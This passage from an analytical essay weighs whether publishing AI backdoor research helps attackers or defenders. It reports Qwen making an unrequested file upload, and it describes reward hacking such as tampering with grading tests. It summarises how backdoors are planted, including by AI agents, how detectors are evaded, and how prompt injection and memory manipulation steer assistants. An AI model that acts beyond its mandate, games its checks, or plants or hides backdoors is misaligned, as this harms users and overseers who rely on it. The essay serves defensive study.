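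Cohere said it could not tell whether the behavior was deliberate or left over from training. Its co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that the company's own models had also developed strange behaviors in training, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere competes with Alibaba, and it published no comparable tests of its own models or of American ones, so its results don't show whether Qwen is unusual. Alibaba had not answered journalists' questions by October 27.

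The destination did not look like a working collection point either. Franzen's publication, VentureBeat, sent a request to the storage address and got a reply saying the address did not exist. It might have existed on the day of the test, but nobody has shown that anyone controlled it.

The security company Check Point tested this in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published on October 29. It replayed the recorded command 64 times, stopping each time just before the destination and letting the model fill it in. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Someone who plants a backdoor to steal data needs the data to reach a destination they control, so this result is hard to reconcile with such a backdoor. Check Point also found that swapping the names of two transfer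 tools in an earlier command changed how likely the model was to use the network. A habit of completing familiar-looking commands could easily be that sensitive to wording.

Wes also explains that each replay began after the model had started to use a tool, so the replays are evidence about how the model chooses a destination, not about how often or why it begins an upload that nobody requested. Although there is no proof of a backdoor, Wes advises companies not to give the model broad authority until someone has investigated further.

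Cohere failed to reproduce the upload with the same prompt, which is further evidence against a backdoor. If there was a trigger, it was probably not in the prompt. It could have been something else about the test, or the backdoor could work only very rarely. A backdoor that unreliable would be very hard to catch, but also of little use to whoever planted it.

After developers asked for more evidence, Cohere released its test records. According to Bot Mutiny, one person who had doubted Cohere's account read them and found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor.

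### DeepSeek's insecure code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese open-weight model, wrote code with serious security flaws 19 percent of the time on ordinary tasks, and about 27 percent of the time when the prompt also mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Some other topics that are politically sensitive in China had similar effects, although they were irrelevant to the programming. In one respect this looks more like a backdoor than the Qwen upload does, since it happened repeatedly and under a known condition.

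CrowdStrike still thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write bad code for particular people. It suggested that training the model to respect the official political line, as Chinese rules require, might have given it negative associations with certain subjects, and that worse code was a side effect. The size of the effect also makes sabotage doubtful, since nearly one program in five had serious flaws anyway and a saboteur would probably want more than a moderate increase.

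One group of models in *Sleeper Agents* also wrote insecure code under a particular condition, but researchers had planted that behavior. Someone with only the weights could measure how strong such an effect was but would struggle to prove that it was intentional. A company or government caught with a weak backdoor could therefore call it a training artifact, and many experts would find that believable because similar effects arose by accident in Qwen and DeepSeek.

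### Manipulation that did spread

People have manipulated AI systems for profit when it was easy. In February 2026 Microsoft described companies whose web pages had buttons offering to summarize the page with AI. Clicking one sent the visitor's AI assistant a request for a summary and a less obvious instruction, such as to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant with a long-term memory might then favor the company in later conversations. Over 60 days Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Free tools for making the buttons were already available, and their makers advertised them as a way to become more visible to AI assistants.

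In this case, real companies deliberately used published tools to manipulate ordinary users' assistants. It would be a clear case of backdoor misuse, except that the companies changed the assistants' memory, which users can usually read and delete, rather than the weights. Microsoft counted attempts, and nobody knows how many of them changed a recommendation.

Others have tried to influence AI systems through the public web. Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but few people visited the sites. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. Academic researchers ran a different test later that year and got about 5 percent. They thought chatbots used the network mainly on subjects that better sources had not covered. Some of this influence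 comes from chatbots searching the web while they answer, so these results do not show that the articles changed any model in training.

In older cases, people corrupted training itself. In 2016 Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat racist abuse within a day of its release. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on preventing abuse, reported in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts within a few months to skew Gmail's spam filter by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Both systems learned directly from what the public sent them, so the attackers needed no special access. They also had no reason to hide a trigger. The spammers, for example, wanted the filter to let their mail through every time.

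Insiders have tampered with AI systems as well. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for sabotaging the training of a research model. In May 2025 xAI said that an unauthorized change to the standing instructions of its chatbot, Grok, had caused it to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The change only required editing some text, and users noticed its effects almost immediately, whereas a backdoor in the weights would have been much harder to plant and to notice.

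By contrast, many people have used published methods for removing models' refusals, mostly on their own copies of open-weight models, where they had no one to deceive.

### Why there are so few known attacks

One possible reason is that attackers have easier options. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, compared academic research on attacking machine learning with what criminals were doing at the time. Researchers mostly studied attacks that required detailed mathematical knowledge of the target model. The team examined phishing pages that had given one company's AI detector trouble and found simple tricks, such as blurring a logo or covering part of it.

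Attackers have an even easier alternative, prompt injection, now that AI agents read web pages and email. The attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, and the agent may follow them. The attacker needs no access to the model or its training data. If the first attempt fails, they can rewrite the instructions and try again the same day, while someone who poisons training data may wait months for the model to be released. The companies that wanted AI assistants to recommend them delivered their instructions through a button, though they could in principle have tried to poison training data.

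This explanation has good support for ordinary criminals, because we can see what they did instead. The explanation also suggests that some of the harm from publishing could come later. If developers learn to block prompt injection and hosting sites get better at removing malicious files, backdoors will become more attractive by comparison, and the papers will still be available.

Another possibility is that attackers have planted backdoors that nobody has found. If outsiders would discover one in ten of the backdoors in popular models, there could be 28 of them and still about a 5 percent chance that nobody had discovered any. If outsiders would discover half, there could be only about four for about the same chance. Nobody knows the real discovery rate, and it probably varies a lot with the kind of behavior. The Qwen case suggests that an odd network connection in a popular open-weight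 model has a fair chance of being noticed, since a competitor spotted a single attempt and outside researchers examined it within days. A model that occasionally wrote slightly weaker code for one customer would be much harder to catch.

The companies that publish reports on attackers are not well placed to notice a backdoored model either. In February 2026 Google described government-backed hackers who used its Gemini models to study targets and write phishing messages, and others who tried to copy Gemini by collecting its answers. OpenAI and Anthropic also report mainly on people misusing models that work as intended. These companies can monitor accounts on their own services, but they cannot see what an open-weight model does on someone else's computer. Microsoft's security products run on many business computers and might record the damage a backdoored agent did, but an investigator who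 didn't examine the weights could mistake the cause for a prompt injection or an ordinary error.

An undetected backdoor attack is most plausible from a state, which would have the skill and could wait. Intruders altered SolarWinds' software and got it to customers for about nine months before anyone noticed, and that was ordinary code, which is easier to inspect than a model's weights. A state that had planted a good backdoor in a popular model might also save it for an emergency, so there would be no attack to investigate yet.

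Published methods may also work badly outside the laboratory. Researchers usually control all of training and present the trigger themselves, which few attackers can do. People who download open-weight models often retrain or compress them, and many switch to a newer model within months. An attacker who uploads a doctored model also has to persuade people to use it instead of the developer's original. Even researchers who build model organisms have trouble making them reliable, as the outside check of AuditBench's models showed.

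However, neither *Sleeper Agents* nor the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues found any sign that large models are safer than small ones, and Lazarus avoids training altogether. These results suggest that technical obstacles are shrinking and now hold attackers back less than limited access and the lack of a good reason to attack.

All three explanations are probably partly true, for different attackers. Criminals have easier ways to make money, and amateurs would struggle to make the methods work on a model that people actually use. We can learn almost nothing about states from the public record, because it would look about the same whether they had planted several backdoors or none.

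Nine years without a clear case is also not very long. Criminals took about ten years to start using the method in Young and Yung's ransomware paper, probably because they lacked something other than the idea. People who might plant backdoors may have lacked a worthwhile target, since until recently most language models could only produce text. Companies are now giving AI agents access to their files, code and payment systems, so a backdoor planted today could do much more damage than one planted in 2017.

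## Have published backdoor methods led to defenses that work?

Researchers have used published backdoor methods to build many detectors, and the best ones catch most of the backdoors in their developers' own tests. Publication has clearly helped defenders do research, but it is harder to judge whether it has made anyone safer. That depends on whether researchers needed a published attack or a released model to build a defense, whether the defense works against an attacker who has read about it, and whether anyone uses it.

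### Detectors before 2026

BadNets, the 2017 attack on a road-sign classifier, soon led to defenses. In 2018, two of the BadNets researchers helped develop one that deletes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate and then retrains the model. Another early method searched for a small pattern that would make a classifier put every image in the same category, as a planted trigger does. That search is manageable with only a few categories, but Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that it scales badly to language models, which often choose each piece of text from more than 32,000 possibilities.

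In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI program to speed up work on backdoor detection. It gave research teams clean and backdoored models, and NIST scored the teams' detectors on models they had not seen. This allowed fair comparisons between detectors, but the backdoors in the test models were much like those in the models the teams had been given.

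Anthropic's 2024 detector, which monitored a model's internal activity, depended on the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods require prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender rarely has. The detector could still raise an alarm while a model is in use, but it would not help someone decide whether to install the model.

### A scanner for sleeper agents

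In February 2026, Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft described a scanner meant to find a backdoor using only the model's files, even when the trigger and behavior are unknown. The scanner relies on two side effects of planting a backdoor.

The scanner relies partly on models' tendency to memorize some of their training text. Backdoored models turned out to repeat poisoned examples especially readily. The scanner prompts the model 510 times, with different settings, to produce text resembling its training data. It then picks out fragments that recur, using a technique biologists developed to find repeated patterns in DNA.

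The other side effect is that a trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each word affects the processing of the others. The backdoored models processed the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also made their output more predictable and different from what they would otherwise have written. The scanner keeps the ten fragments that best match these signs and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers. It does not have to find the whole trigger, because part of one was often enough to activate the backdoor.

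The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, which had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The team made 45 of them, following the Sleeper Agents experiment, and downloaded the other two. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed hostile phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13.

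The researchers also ran two earlier detectors on their models, and neither did as well as its developers had reported. On one group of 12 models, the new scanner caught 83 percent, while the older detectors caught 77 and 42 percent. One of the older detectors found nothing among the fixed-phrase models unless the researchers told it exactly what behavior to look for. Outsiders need to know how to make backdoored models to check detectors this way, so publishing the methods has a real benefit.

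Bullwinkel and colleagues note that they studied mainly fixed triggers, and that a trigger that depends on context might escape the scanner. They add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that finding part of it would no longer help. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the behavior is only partly true, because its last step uses one test for fixed output and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made a model subtly favor one company would need a new test. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the scanner practical, while Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) more cautiously calls the research groundwork for a practical scanner.

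### Searching for a hidden goal

Some auditors look for a hidden goal without assuming a trigger exists. In the 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and was trained not to confess to it. The investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

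The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. This tool used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. With it, the investigator succeeded in 87 percent of audits on the easiest group of models. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

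Tools for examining a model's internal activity helped less. On the easiest group, they raised success on average from 40 to 47 percent. A tool meant to make the model more honest reduced success across all the models to 22 percent. Some tools produced good evidence that the investigator ignored or misread, so a tool that works well by itself may not help an auditor.

Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so an AI investigator would probably do better today. An attacker could also use the stronger models to train a doctored model to withstand better questioning.

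### ToxScreen's 800 models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models so that others could test detectors. The models have 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Their backdoors make them stop refusing harmful requests, label dangerous requests as safe, or write negatively, in general or about one famous person. The team assumed that a defender has the model's weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model.

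Three of the tested methods construct a trigger by repeatedly adjusting a string of text until the model misbehaves. They never found the planted trigger, only jailbreaks, which are wordings that bypass a model's refusals even if nobody has tampered with the model.

Trying a long list of words worked better. The researchers inserted about 24,000 randomly chosen vocabulary entries into test prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the bad behavior followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. However, the researchers had put it on the list themselves and inserted every candidate where the trigger belonged, help that a real defender would not have. Some of the successes also mean little. One model was so badly damaged that 97 percent of random words changed its answer, so the researchers could learn nothing from the trigger ranking first. In another model, so many other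 words worked that the trigger ranked 345th.

In a post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a more sophisticated scan. It measures how strongly a piece of text disconnects the model's refusals from the weights that normally produce them, on the theory that a planted trigger does this more sharply than a jailbreak. Combined with a measure of refusal, the scan recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time, while two of the methods that construct a trigger never recovered it. The comparison favors the scan, because it chose from a list of candidates while the other methods had to build the trigger from nothing. Still, the theory seems sound, because in the paper the same measurement removed most false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers.

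The post also argues that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. Models have many harmless behaviors that resemble backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt asks for it. This is a good argument against searching for unusual behavior in general, but it doesn't rule out all detection. Microsoft's scanner found most of its triggers using memorized training examples, which are evidence of how someone planted the backdoor, not of what it does.

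### Finding edited weights

That scanner would probably miss a backdoor planted with Lazarus, the Microsoft technique that edits a few neurons. Lazarus does not retrain the model on poisoned examples, so the model may have none to repeat. Two of the scanner's developers also worked on Lazarus, and their team looked for traces of the editing in the weights.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave two AI systems 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time, with up to two hours for each and no original for comparison. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the edited models and called none of them clean, but it gave no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the clean models but also 47 of the edited ones. Neither system could reliably tell a user that a model was safe. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026)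 describes the threat as detectable by the most advanced AI agents, which is true of many of the edited models.

The team then built an automatic detector from five measurements of the weights. Two of the measurements came from studying how the AI auditors recognized edited models. With those two alone, the detector caught 32 of 35 edited test models but wrongly flagged ten of 31 clean ones. The other three came from knowing how Lazarus works, and adding them reduced the false alarms to three without changing the number of edited models caught. This is a rare direct measure of what defenders gain from knowing an attack's design, though the numbers are small.

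The team made all the edited models from three originals using the same technique, so the detector might miss a different kind of edit. The paper gave defenders a detector they needed if attackers would have discovered Lazarus anyway, but otherwise the detector mainly repairs a problem that the paper created.

Comparing a model with its original is more reliable. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a lot, so a defender can tell the two apart even in a model with legitimate modifications. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe." *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also compares models to find backdoors, and cites ToxScreen and several published attacks.

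The comparison is only as trustworthy as the original. A digital signature can show who released a set of weights and whether anyone has changed them since, but not whether they already contained a backdoor when released.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who could remove backdoors from any model would not need to detect them. *BackFlush* (2026) presents a method designed to remove backdoors and reports much better results than standard safety training gave in *Sleeper Agents*. In tests across several types of trigger, the method reduced the backdoors' success rate from 95–99 percent to less than 1 percent, and the models still handled ordinary text well.

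The same paper detects backdoors by adding new ones, which a model learns more easily if it already has some. But it demonstrated this method on a model with only about a billion weights. In *Sleeper Agents*, safety training easily removed backdoors from small models, so success at that size is weak evidence that the method would work on the largest models.

Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of their models, hoping that a backdoor would depend on fewer parts than general knowledge does. This partly worked against backdoors that suppressed refusals. Deleting half of one type of component cut the attack's success rate from about 21 percent to between 7 and 10 percent, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The method worked badly against backdoors that made the models write negatively. Deleting 90 percent raised the attack's success rate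 from 46 percent to between 61 and 81 percent, while general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, and they could not explain why.

### Attackers who know about the defense

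A published detector can still protect people if attackers have to give something up to evade it, and *SpecGuard* (2026) gives some evidence that this is possible. Companies often speed up a large model by having a small one predict the next words, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* monitors the acceptance rate to detect backdoors, because an active backdoor makes the large model's output differ from what the small one predicts.

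The researchers then trained backdoored models to evade the detector. When the backdoor stayed fully effective, the detector still ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 92 percent of the time. Stronger evasion made detection harder but also badly weakened the backdoor. None of the attacks they tried had both a high success rate and a low chance of detection, though a more inventive attacker might achieve both.

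*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests its detector on a model built to fool detectors that rely on internal activity. The new detector does not rely on internal activity, and it identified the triggered prompts perfectly. This result shows the value of having several kinds of detector, but the test is weaker than *SpecGuard*'s because the model was built to evade a different kind of detector.

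Hughes and colleagues tried to hide their own backdoors by suppressing the side effects that detectors look for, which roughly doubled the computing power needed. The hiding succeeded fairly often with backdoors that made smaller models write negatively. But backdoors that stopped models from refusing requests worked only about 9 percent of the time when hidden, compared with 39 percent otherwise. In one model with 8 billion weights, the process destroyed the backdoor and about half of the model's general ability.

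An attacker can also switch to a kind of backdoor that existing defenses were not designed for. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) reports that four established defenses barely reduced the success of a new type. On two of the models, the backdoor still worked nearly every time against almost all of the defenses. The paper attributes this failure to the defenses looking mainly for oddities in the user's input.

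### Do defenders benefit from moving second?

Souly and colleagues published their finding about 250 poisoned documents in October 2025 and argued that publication favored defenders. They wrote that the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender "can adaptively inspect their dataset and the trained model afterwards". They added that defenders should not be caught unprepared by an attack they had thought impossible.

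The argument is strongest for a developer who has the training data. If all the training documents for the largest model tested were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them, too many for anyone to find the 250 poisoned ones by reading. But a filter would not have to find them all. In the experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, so removing 150 of the 250 would have stopped it. False alarms also do little harm at this stage, because a developer can discard a million harmless documents with little effect. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant 2,500 documents, and the filter would then have to remove 96 percent of them, but planting ten times as many would also give the developer more chances to notice a pattern.

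They found the same thing in fine-tuning. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered far more than their share of the total. A developer can check fine-tuning data more thoroughly because there is much less of it. The finding is therefore most useful to developers, who now know they cannot rely on a large training set to dilute an attack.

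Most other people cannot inspect the data at all, and which defenses they can use depends on what they have.

| Defense | What it requires | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The data | The developer |
| Comparing weights | The suspect weights and a trustworthy original | The developer, and sometimes a hosting site or user |
| Microsoft's scanner | The suspect weights | Anyone with an open-weight model |
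| Scanning a vocabulary for triggers | The suspect weights and a good guess about the behavior | An auditor with a specific suspicion |
| An alarm while the model runs | Control of the computers running it | The company that operates the model |
| Questioning the model | The ability to send prompts | Almost anyone, though paid services may block the best techniques |

A user with neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model can still act after the attacker does, but gains much less from it. The tools that remain missed some backdoors even in tests that favored the defender. A customer who can only send prompts through a paid service has about the same access as the one team that failed in the exercise by Marks and colleagues.

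Sometimes the attacker moves second too, because someone who plans to upload a doctored model can first test it against every published detector. Attackers who poison public text usually can't run such tests, since the developer trains the model later and may use private filters. The argument that defenders move second is therefore much stronger for data poisoning, which Souly and colleagues were writing about, than for uploaded models.

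Defenders have one lasting advantage with uploaded models. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the attacker cannot improve the backdoor in it, but the person who downloaded it can scan it again whenever a better detector appears. This helps only if they rescan it before anyone uses the backdoor.

### Are laboratory backdoors too easy to find?

Hughes and colleagues are unusually critical of their own test models. Like most researchers in the field, they planted backdoors with fine-tuning that takes little compute, and this changed the models in ways that ordinary testing might reveal. On a test of truthfulness, some scored up to 10 percentage points higher than versions fine-tuned without poisoned examples, and others up to 7.5 points lower. Many also became easier to jailbreak. No careful company would deploy such a model, so detecting its backdoor may not protect anyone.

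They also think that researchers rely too much on specific phrases as triggers. Newer models are better at recognizing what situation they are in, so a capable attacker could use a circumstance that no short phrase describes as a trigger. Trying every word in the vocabulary would not find it. Hughes and colleagues say in their paper that such triggers are the most dangerous in practice, and that the attacks they present are not the ones that worry them most.

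They still defend testing on simple backdoors, because a defense that fails on those will probably fail on sophisticated ones. In *AuditBench*, the best tools lost most of their advantage on the models with stronger training, which fits the related warning that success on easy cases may not carry over to hard ones.

In some ToxScreen models, though, the search failed because the backdoor was crude. It damaged the model so that many random words also set off the backdoor behavior, which hid the real trigger. A cleaner backdoor might have been easier to find. A defense's failure on a badly made test model may therefore be due more to the model than to the defense.

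The objection about damaged models also applies only if users test models carefully. Thousands of people download modified models that nobody has tested well, and a crude backdoor could work against them. The objection also doesn't apply to Lazarus, which does much less damage. One edited model completed 37 of 88 computer tasks, compared with 41 before the edit, a difference that could be chance. Zeng and colleagues never saw it produce the attacker's command on the ordinary prompts they tested, but they measured what the model would write next in recorded sessions without letting it act freely. Lazarus also uses a fixed trigger, so the objection about triggers still applies.

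### Who uses these defenses

Some developers audit their own models. Anthropic, for instance, has used automated auditing agents to assess new Claude models before release. There is much less public evidence that anyone routinely scans downloaded models for planted behavior. Zeng and colleagues write that such inspection should become routine instead of requiring a specialized investigation, which suggests that it usually still requires one.

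False alarms are one likely reason. Suppose a site hosts a million models, and 100 of them have the kind of backdoor the Lazarus detector was designed to find. If the detector were as accurate as it was in the team's test, it would catch about 91 of these and wrongly flag about 97,000 clean models. The site couldn't investigate them all and could hardly delete them. Even if the detector flagged only 1 percent of clean models, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

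A company choosing among three open-weight models has an easier problem because, if a detector flags one, the company can pick another without finding out whether the alarm was real. Running an AI auditor for up to two hours on every upload would be very expensive for hosting sites, but they could afford to do it for the few hundred most popular models.

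## Does publication still matter when AI systems can devise the methods and read the papers?

AI systems helped design the detector for Lazarus, and an earlier one supplied the central idea for the attack. Zeng and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.5, working as a coding agent, discovered that idea "autonomously" in February 2026, nine months before they published it. If people can get a backdoor method by asking an AI system, withholding papers may not protect anyone. But AI systems also learn from published text, so papers about misbehavior could change how later models behave even if no attacker reads them.

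### Backdoors that AI agents devised

Claude had at least some human guidance. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked it to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Claude then worked out much of the technique and refined it over several experiments. The question was a useful hint because it ruled out the usual approach, and Papailiopoulos knew enough to recognize a good answer. His team spent the following months turning the early version into a reliable attack, testing it on different models and developing defenses.

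In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Purdue and Stony Brook universities left more of the work to AI. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 plant backdoors in five small open-weight models that interpret images. Three of these models screen pictures for harmful content, and two answer questions about documents. When the trigger was present, the screening models labeled dangerous pictures as safe, and the document models gave an answer the researchers had chosen.

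The backdoors worked on 93 to 100 percent of test images in the screening models and 78 to 100 percent in the document readers, and accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Each completed run cost about $10 to $29 in AI fees, not counting the computer. The runs on screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours. As with Lazarus, an attacker would still have to replace the weights of a model already in use or persuade someone to adopt the altered copy.

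Other companies' models can do this too. Dabholkar and colleagues cite a blog post whose author used Google's Gemini to plant a simple backdoor in a language model with fewer than a billion weights. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) compared five AI systems on three kinds of neural network and found that some were much better at planting backdoors than others.

### What AI does to the inequality

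In the earlier example, publication raised the number of attempts from 10 a year to 15, and defenders who had been stopping 20 percent then had to stop about 47 percent to keep successful attacks from increasing. Suppose AI gives the method to four more attackers a year, all of whom would otherwise have needed the paper. There would then be 14 attempts without publication and still 15 with it. Without publication, defenders would still stop 20 percent, and 11.2 attacks would succeed. With publication, they would only need to stop about 25 percent to keep successful attacks at that level.

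This is a strong argument for publishing, but it depends on AI replacing the paper. AI could also make the paper more useful, because a novice can learn from the paper what to ask for and a coding agent can write the code that the paper leaves out. The table illustrates how much this could matter, again with invented numbers and with defenders stopping 20 percent of attacks before publication.

| Effect of AI on attackers | Attempts without the paper | Attempts with the paper | Share that defenders must stop to break even |
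|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 15 | 47% |
| It replaces the paper | 14 | 15 | 25% |
| It raises both numbers by 40 percent | 14 | 21 | 47% |
| It helps only people who have the paper | 10 | 20 | 60% |

In the last case, AI makes withholding more valuable. So secrecy may still be useful even if an AI system can produce a backdoor. To find out, we need to know how many people could get a backdoor from AI alone, and how many more could if they also had the paper.

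Defenders can use AI as well. Dabholkar and colleagues had an AI agent inspect the weights of their models without a clean copy for comparison, and it flagged every backdoored model and none of the clean ones. However, the test included only seven backdoored models, and AI auditors did much worse in the larger Lazarus test. Still, a developer whose agents can find both the attack and the signs of it has less to learn from a paper, so even the 25 percent in the second case could be hard to reach.

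### Reasons to think withholding still helps

Experts ran these experiments. Dabholkar and colleagues write that planting a backdoor is possible by simply "asking an agent to do it", but they also gave the agents a prepared workspace, editing tools, sample images, a general method to follow and a scoring system that measured how well each attempt worked. Anyone who could set all this up was already fairly close to being able to plant a backdoor.

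However, someone only has to supply that expertise once. The researchers put their full instructions online, so the next person can start from those. Their paper is evidence that AI can replace a recipe, but it may also give part of one to people who could not have designed the experiment. This is closer to the last row of the table than to the second.

Experts can also tell whether the result is any good. Dabholkar and colleagues tested six of their backdoored models after compressing them in two standard ways, as many users do to save memory. Only one kept its backdoor and its normal behavior under both kinds. Several others gave garbled or useless answers, which a user would notice immediately. A novice might upload such a model without learning that it was broken. But the agents did much of their own checking. In the runs on screening models, they used 64 to 90 percent of their tests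 of the target model to look for weaknesses and repair side effects, so a novice may soon not need to know what to check.

Commercial models may also refuse to help. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight *TrojanMaxxing* runs, although another passage in the paper suggests they stopped two. Opus 5.5 completed all five of its runs. The researchers presented the task as harmless model editing, so the experiment did not measure how often a model would refuse someone who openly asked for a backdoor.

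If companies blocked all requests to edit weights, they would also block people who have good reasons to make them. For example, the researchers who introduced this kind of editing used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model better at math. Companies can also look at what a customer does over weeks and close the account, which might deter a criminal more than a single refusal would. An attacker could avoid both safeguards by using a capable enough open-weight model with its refusals removed.

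### Did the AI systems learn it from earlier papers?

The *TrojanMaxxing* agents had no internet access, but they presumably learned about backdoors from research in their training data. Zeng and colleagues cite papers from 2020 and 2022 in which researchers planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing the weights directly, and one from 2024 that used lightweight editing on language models. Even the 2018 defense that deleted rarely active neurons relied on the idea that a backdoor may hide in them. Claude may have combined ideas that were already public.

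AI systems may be able to supply backdoor methods partly because researchers published them. In that case, nobody can withdraw the existing papers, but withholding a truly new idea could still keep it out of AI systems' answers until someone reinvented it. If AI systems can instead work out such ideas from a general understanding of neural networks, withholding them gains much less time.

Anthropic described Opus 5.5 in September 2026, before the Lazarus paper came out in November, so the model could not have learned the method from the published paper. Yet its agents also often used mostly inactive neurons. Dabholkar and colleagues cite Lazarus, so they knew about it by the time they wrote up their work, but the method they summarize for the agents does not include this trick. It therefore looks as if people who could run such an experiment did not need the Lazarus paper. This evidence comes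 from one company's models, which probably learned from much of the same text, and it does not show what a less skilled person could do.

### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would ask people with little machine-learning experience to plant a working backdoor in a model. Some would get an AI agent, some the published paper, some both and some neither. If people with only the agent succeeded as often as people with both, the agent would have made the paper unnecessary. If people with both did far better, publication would still matter a great deal. The researchers could report the success rates without releasing anyone's method, and could repeat the experiment with machine-learning engineers, for whom the answer may be different.

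Before deciding whether to publish a new attack, a team could ask several companies' AI systems to look for attacks of that general kind and see whether they find the same one. Someone who does not know the answer should write the question, because an expert can easily give away half the solution, as Papailiopoulos's question may have done. If several systems found the attack within a few hours, keeping it secret would do little good. If none found it after days of trying, the team would have a good reason to wait. That result would soon be out of date, though, so the team would need to repeat the test whenever a much better model came out.

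Testing whether AI systems depend on earlier backdoor research is harder. Researchers would have to train a model on data without those papers and see whether it could still devise a backdoor. For a model as capable as the ones in these experiments, that would cost far more than the other tests. To measure refusals, they would need only ordinary customer accounts and honestly worded requests.

### How writing about misbehavior affects models

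Publishing could also do harm without any attacker. Models train on public text that includes writing about AI, and they may pick up expectations from it about how AI systems behave. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025). Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored instead of doing the work properly. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests that check its program.

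The researchers trained models of five sizes on one of two sets of artificial documents. One set claimed that Claude often engages in reward hacking, and the other claimed that it does not. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behavior. They then tested whether the models would mislead users or break rules on writing tasks, flatter users' political views, or exploit weaknesses in the code that graded them.

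In the largest model, the documents claiming that Claude cheats roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking. The share of written reasoning about earning a high score rose from under 1 percent to several percent in the largest models. Documents claiming that Claude does not cheat reduced reward hacking. Ordinary training in being helpful and harmless then removed the increase in reward hacking, to within the experiment's margin of error.

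Hu and colleagues described their work as preliminary, and they used a very large amount of text. Their larger set of documents contained about 112 million words, as much as 11,000 papers of 10,000 words each. Most of the effect had appeared after about 40 percent of that, which is still more than 4,000 papers making the same claim. Researchers are unlikely to write that much about any one kind of misbehavior. On the other hand, a large training set did little to weaken the effect of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues tested, and nobody has shown whether it would weaken the effect of ordinary writing about AI.

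A year later, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added such text during pretraining, the first stage of training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, noticeably increased misaligned behavior. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

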